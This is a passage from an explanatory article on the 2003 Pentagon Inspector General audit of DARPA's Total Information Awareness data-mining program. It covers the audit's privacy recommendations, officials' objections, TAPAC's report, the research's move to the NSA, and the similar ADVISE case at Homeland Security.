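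The auditors listed projected funding for TIA's component programs, which gives a rough idea of TIA's priorities. The table below groups those figures by the years they cover.

| Fiscal years covered | Components and projected funding, in millions of dollars | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery 44.6; automated analysis of foreign-language material 156.7 | 201.3 |
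| 2002–2004 | Identifying people at a distance 32.2; predicting terrorist groups' behavior 41.7; early detection of biological attacks 33.4 | 107.3 |
| 2003–2005 | Genisys 22.8; Genisys Privacy Protection 13.8; social network analysis 7.4; detecting misinformation 20.0; Genoa II collaboration tools 50.8 | 114.8 |
| 2004–2005 | Recognizing human activities 15.0; face recognition 17.1; rapid wargaming 16.9; FutureMAP 8.0 | 57.0 |
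| Total | | 480.4 |

Genisys Privacy Protection's $13.8 million is about 2.9 percent of the total. This percentage is approximate because the figures cover different years and two translation programs had no cost figure. The total also leaves out the $53.8 million for the program that would combine the components.

A fairer comparison would arguably leave out programs such as those on translation and biological attacks, which had less to do with searching personal records. The four main data search programs, Genisys, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, social network analysis and misinformation detection, had $94.8 million between them. On that comparison, DARPA planned to spend about 15 cents on privacy technology for every dollar it spent on search tools, though the two amounts still do not cover exactly the same years. Including the money for the outside institutes would raise privacy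 technology's share a little, but the auditors did not give those amounts.

### Real data and possible violations

The most serious dispute was over whether DARPA's partners were already testing TIA on information about Americans. In a May report, DARPA had assured Congress that its research used only wholly synthetic data or intelligence that the government had obtained legally and could lawfully use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concluded from the same report that DARPA was testing TIA on "real data" about U.S. persons, apparently from the department's intelligence files, and said so in its *Review of May 20 Report on Total Information Awareness*.

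EFF relied mainly on one of Poindexter's draft directives, under which DARPA staff and contractors would "analyze real data with various tools to examine real problems" during experiments. The passage does not specify that the data concerned Americans, but the directive as a whole dealt with information about U.S. persons. The Congressional Research Service had also mentioned such information in its description of the Fort Belvoir tests. EFF was therefore probably right that the data included some information about Americans, but nobody published how much there was or what the analysts did with it.

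DARPA's assurance could also be true, because it concerned whether the government held the data lawfully. The auditors recorded DARPA's further claim that using such intelligence did not affect the privacy interests of U.S. persons. The assurance does not justify that claim, because an American named in a lawful intelligence file still has an interest in who searches the file and what other records they connect to it.

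The auditors repeated DARPA's description of where the data came from without reporting any test of it. They later stated that their report "does not assert or conclude" that any privacy violations had occurred. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering wanted them to go further and say that there were none. To support that conclusion, they would have had to examine the intelligence records used in the experiments and check how analysts had searched them.

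## The recommendations, the Pentagon's answers and what followed

### The two recommendations

The auditors addressed both recommendations to the under secretary for acquisition, who was to coordinate with DARPA's director. The first was to perform a privacy impact assessment before continuing research on "Terrorism Information Awareness type technology." The auditors wanted the assessment, at a minimum, to identify any personal information involved; document how the government would collect, use, disclose and destroy it; assess the privacy risks and the options for reducing them; make clear who was accountable for privacy; and create a consistent process for checking technical and legal compliance.

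The second recommendation was to appoint a privacy ombudsman, or an equivalent official, specifically for this type of technology. Working with the General Counsel's office, the ombudsman would assess the technology's effect on privacy and balance the need for identifying information against people's right to be free from unwarranted intrusion. The ombudsman would also make sure that existing law, including the Privacy Act, authorized any use of personal information, and that safeguards protected its confidentiality during development and after a transfer to another agency.

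That last duty was perhaps the most useful, because it would have made one official responsible for privacy both before and after DARPA handed the tools to other agencies. DARPA had left it to those agencies to protect privacy once the tools were in use. But the auditors did not specify what the ombudsman could do if DARPA ignored the advice, and the office that would appoint the ombudsman was the same one that had approved TIA without asking for a privacy plan.

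### The officials' objections

Tether and his immediate superior, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, responded to a draft of the audit with management comments, the formal written replies that auditors print with the final report.

Tether complained that the auditors had not addressed the senators' main worry. He wanted them to state explicitly that DARPA was not developing a system for domestic law enforcement. He wrote that DARPA had acknowledged in its February 2003 strategic plan and its May report that police might use TIA, but that Congress and other authorities would have to approve that first. In response, the auditors attached their letters to the senators and pointed out that senior Pentagon officials had publicly named law enforcement as a likely recipient.

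Both sides had a point. DARPA's partners in the experiments were military and intelligence organizations, but saying only that TIA was not for the police would have misled readers about where the Pentagon expected the technology to be used. The need for congressional approval does not explain DARPA's early planning, because the Wyden amendment created that requirement only in February 2003, when the experiments were already under way.

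Tether also wanted the auditors to state more clearly that no law required an assessment. They replied that they had already acknowledged this and were recommending one as a matter of prudence. In the reply quoted by Nextgov, Tether accepted that any organization deciding to use TIA's products should do an assessment "if applicable", but argued that the current development partners should not have to. That would have exempted the organizations that were already applying the tools to real intelligence.

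The Director of Defense Research and Engineering replied on behalf of the under secretary. He argued that limiting the research to intelligence and synthetic data showed deliberate concern for privacy, at a level suited to a research project. He added that DARPA had formed review boards and funded research on safeguards while it waited for the White House's guidance on assessments. Aldridge himself created the boards, after the Senate had voted to restrict the program, so they are a poor example of early concern. The auditors answered only in general terms, repeating that the department needed to address privacy at the earliest stages.

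The auditors also declined to give him the statement he wanted, that TIA had violated no privacy policy, but such a statement might not have changed much. The National Research Council later observed that TIA could be said to comply with the law and still raise serious concern, because it would have given government investigators a new power to search everyday records.

### Accepting the boards in place of an assessment

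The Director agreed to the first recommendation, but his comments changed its meaning. He wrote that the internal board and TAPAC were "equivalent processes" to an assessment, and that continuing reviews of TIA projects were enough during research. He said formal assessments should come later, before anyone authorized the tools for operational use. The auditors replied in a single sentence that his comments satisfied the intent of the recommendation.

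It is hard to see how. The table compares the five elements the auditors asked for with what the two boards are known to have produced.

| Required element | Internal oversight board | TAPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the personal information involved | No published inventory | Studied government data mining in general |
| Document its collection, use, disclosure and destruction | No published record | No such record for TIA's experiments |
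| Assess risks and ways to reduce them | Part of its task according to DARPA, but no published result | Yes, for data mining in general, in March 2004 |
| Make accountability for privacy clear | Chaired by the responsible under secretary, with no official named for privacy | Could only advise |
| Create a structured process for checking compliance | Was to write policies and protocols, but published none | Included a data mining checklist in its March 2004 report |

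The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee (TAPAC) came closest to providing an assessment. Its final report covered risks such as errors in data, false positives and "mission creep", the gradual use of data for new purposes. But TAPAC had not yet reported when the Director called it equivalent to an assessment, and DARPA could not have learned from general advice about data mining what to change in Genisys. The internal board could have ordered an assessment of TIA and reviewed the result, but its existence did not amount to an assessment.

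The auditors wanted an assessment before research continued, because they argued that privacy should shape the design. The Director also changed this timing, offering an assessment before operational use, which was roughly what DARPA had already planned.

The auditors' acceptance is especially odd because they had judged DARPA's technical research on privacy to be less comprehensive than an assessment. By that standard, they should at least have asked what the boards had examined. They did not explain their acceptance, but they may have seen little point in arguing over a program that Congress had mostly ended, or thought a promise of assessments before use was enough. They told both officials that their comments were "responsive" and that no more were needed, so the Pentagon did not have to show them an assessment or set a date for one.

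The Director accepted the second recommendation without recorded comment. He did not name an ombudsman or say when one would be appointed, and the auditors printed no response.

### What remained to assess

The auditors published their report ten weeks after Congress had ended most of TIA. They said their advice would still apply if the concerns about TIA were resolved or the department pursued similar technology. Some of TIA's own work also remained, including the three projects Congress had allowed to continue and the foreign intelligence tools described in the classified annex, though these projects and tools may have overlapped.

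The auditors had wanted an assessment mainly because police might use TIA. Their reasoning applied less to this remaining work, because Congress had now barred police from using the surviving tools. But Congress still allowed intelligence agencies to use them inside the United States if the work was "wholly against non-United States citizens". On its face, that phrase includes permanent residents, whom American privacy law generally protects along with citizens. An assessment could therefore still have examined the tools' effects on permanent residents' privacy.

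### Press and expert reaction

Some headlines were harsher than the audit. The harshest was Fox News' *Pentagon IG Research Project Was Too Intrusive*, since the auditors had criticized a lack of planning and had not called the research intrusive. The article acknowledged that federal law had not required an assessment. Government Executive's *Pentagon failed to study privacy issues in data-mining effort, IG says* was more accurate, though DARPA had commissioned studies of privacy.

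Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Government Executive that the audit was appropriate and "a gentle rebuke." He considered the technology morally neutral and thought the important question was under what conditions the government should use it. He credited the auditors with taking a position somewhat at odds with DARPA's. He pointed out in *FBI Information Sharing Still Faces Obstacles* (2003), published in his newsletter Secrecy News, that defense and intelligence agencies were still pursuing related technologies.

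David Sobel, general counsel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, saw the audit as one of a growing number of calls for privacy assessments. He said the Homeland Security Department had not produced one for its airline passenger screening program after two years of development. He expected TAPAC's report to matter more than the audit.

The law professor Anita Ramasastry described in more detail what an assessment of data mining should cover: which databases the government would use, how it would merge them, who would have access and how it would enforce the limits. She also wanted officials to weigh the benefits and harms of each kind of data. Medical records, for instance, might do little to help catch a terrorist but be very intrusive. Officials would also have to consider whether a more accurate search that covered fewer people was preferable to one that produced many false accusations.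 Ramasastry thought people should be able to correct mistakes and take legal action if a violation harmed them.

This test was more demanding than the auditors' five elements, which did not expressly require evidence that the technology worked or a remedy for people it wrongly flagged. Those were serious omissions for software that might produce hundreds of false leads for each real one. But Ramasastry was too optimistic about the Pentagon's answer. She wrote that DARPA had agreed to both recommendations, and she assumed it would assess similar technology in future. In fact, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had agreed to them, while Tether was still arguing that the current partners should not need an assessment.

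### TAPAC's report and Rumsfeld's response

TAPAC sent its report to Rumsfeld in March 2004, and the Pentagon released it in May. The committee called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends". It attributed the flaws to the program's "perceived insensitivity" to privacy, the way DARPA had presented it to the public, and unclear, inconsistent descriptions of it. The members wrote that DARPA had "stumbled badly" and lost credibility with Congress and the public as a result.

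This criticism partly overlapped with the audit's. The auditors faulted DARPA for leaving something out of the development process, whereas TAPAC in its summary put more weight on how the program looked and how DARPA explained it. The committee gave the audit less than a page in its history of TIA.

TAPAC was more concerned with data mining elsewhere in the government. It considered data mining vital to fighting terrorism but warned that searching the records of people who had done nothing suspicious could become a modern version of the general searches the Bill of Rights was meant to prevent. It listed other programs that used personal information in similar ways and said "TIA-like activities" might be continuing under the exception Congress had made.

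Its 12 recommendations included rules for all data mining in the Defense Department, a privacy officer at policy level and a panel of outside advisers, Nextgov reported. The privacy officer resembled the auditors' ombudsman but would have covered the whole department. That would arguably have worked better, since an official attached to one kind of technology might lose track of it once another office took it over.

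Rumsfeld did not commit to any of these recommendations. In the Department of Defense's *Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee Statement Received* (2004), he thanked the committee's members for "a useful contribution to the national dialogue" and praised them for drawing attention to the balance between privacy and security. The department added that some of the issues were outside its authority and that it expected the committee to brief other agencies. Rumsfeld also suggested that the commission investigating the September 11 attacks might benefit from the findings.

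### What the Pentagon did about the recommendations

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a privacy impact assessment of TIA or its surviving parts, or to have appointed the ombudsman in the years just after the audit. It could have done a classified assessment, although the Director's reply gives little reason to think he intended one during the research phase.

His agreement to the recommendations was also less significant than it sounds. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress*, managers accepted 242 of the 256 audit recommendations made in the first half of fiscal 2004, which included the TIA audit, or offered acceptable alternatives. But they had not finished acting on 211 reports that were more than a year old, some from as early as 1991.

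In August 2010, nearly seven years after the audit, Route Fifty's *DARPA sets privacy rules for its programs* (2010) reported that DARPA had assigned a privacy ombudsman to work with the Defense Department's privacy office. DARPA also planned an outside review panel and asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the ethics of new technology. Kalil (2010), in *DARPA Develops New Privacy Principles*, welcomed the changes on behalf of the White House science office but did not mention the 2003 audit. Route Fifty named TIA as one source of the privacy concerns but did not connect the ombudsman's appointment to the audit.

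The new ombudsman's role was broader than the auditors had proposed, because it was not limited to one type of technology. But the position was inside DARPA, and by 2010 much of the TIA work had long since left the agency. In an undated policy statement, DARPA says it evaluates research programs for their potential effects on privacy and civil liberties and provides ways to reduce them. The policy covers the research stage, when the auditors had wanted an assessment, but it does not commit DARPA to a formal assessment or to publishing one.

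### The surviving research

The National Research Council reported in 2008 that much of TIA's research had moved to a group that built technology mainly for the National Security Agency. The council relied on documents obtained by the *National Journal* and on intelligence sources. Officials had renamed key projects, apparently to conceal their origin, and the funding continued, often under the same contracts.

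The auditors sent the National Security Agency a copy of their report but addressed their recommendations to the under secretary for acquisition and DARPA. After the work moved, it was no longer clear who was supposed to carry them out.

When Congress stopped TIA's funding, it ended some of the research its members might have wanted most, on protecting privacy, while the search technology survived elsewhere. Contractors at the research center PARC had been developing a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between analysts and a database, with the same kinds of controls as Genisys Privacy Protection. Someone independent of the government would have operated the controls. No prototype became public.

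The council also argued that the intervention had freed the surviving research from the legal restrictions on TIA, but that seems too strong. Congress wrote Section 8131 to cover successor programs anywhere in the federal government, and it restricted how agencies could deploy the tools it exempted. The classified annex may have authorized the transferred work, but outsiders could not check whether the agencies stayed within the limits.

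The council sided with the auditors in their main dispute with the Pentagon. It credited Poindexter with "notable steps" to include privacy in the technical research but concluded that officials should consider a technology's effect on privacy before research seriously begins.

### The same omission at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security soon repeated the mistake. In 2003 its science directorate began developing ADVISE, a tool for searching many databases and displaying links among people, organizations and events. According to the department's Inspector General's report *ADVISE Could Support Intelligence Analysis More Effectively* (2007), three pilot versions were running by early 2005 on live data that included personal information. The program's managers did not submit their first preliminary privacy form until late June 2006, and they submitted the others in the second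 half of that year. The full assessments followed in early 2007.

The reasons were similar to DARPA's. The managers had concentrated on engineering and believed that the offices that owned the data were responsible for privacy documents. The department's privacy office had added to the confusion by telling them they did not need an assessment in the initial stages. In July 2006 the office told Congress that the ADVISE tool alone did not mine data, unaware that the pilots had been running for at least 18 months.

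GAO (2007), the auditing arm of Congress, recommended an immediate assessment in February 2007, and the science directorate shut down the pilots in March. Jay Cohen, the under secretary in charge, objected that ADVISE was "little more than an empty framework" until someone added data, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US suspends vast ADVISE data-sifting system*. He also said nobody had broken privacy law. The Department of Homeland Security Inspector General answered that the pilots had contained personal data for one to two years and that analysts had used it at least once to produce classified intelligence.

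The inspector general denied comparing ADVISE with TIA, and the cases do differ. The auditors of ADVISE concluded that the law required assessments of the pilots, whereas DARPA was exempt. Still, ADVISE is probably the best evidence for the Pentagon auditors' warning about wasted money. The department had budgeted about $42 million for it through fiscal 2007, and the inspector general blamed the neglect of privacy for halting it. But intelligence analysts also found one of the pilots hard to use, and the customs and immigration agencies, both potential customers, had concerns about its cost.

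The inspector general recommended that the science directorate appoint a privacy contact to work with the department's privacy office. This contact would be a more modest version of the ombudsman proposed for TIA. Cohen replied that the directorate had recently appointed one, and the inspector general closed the recommendation.
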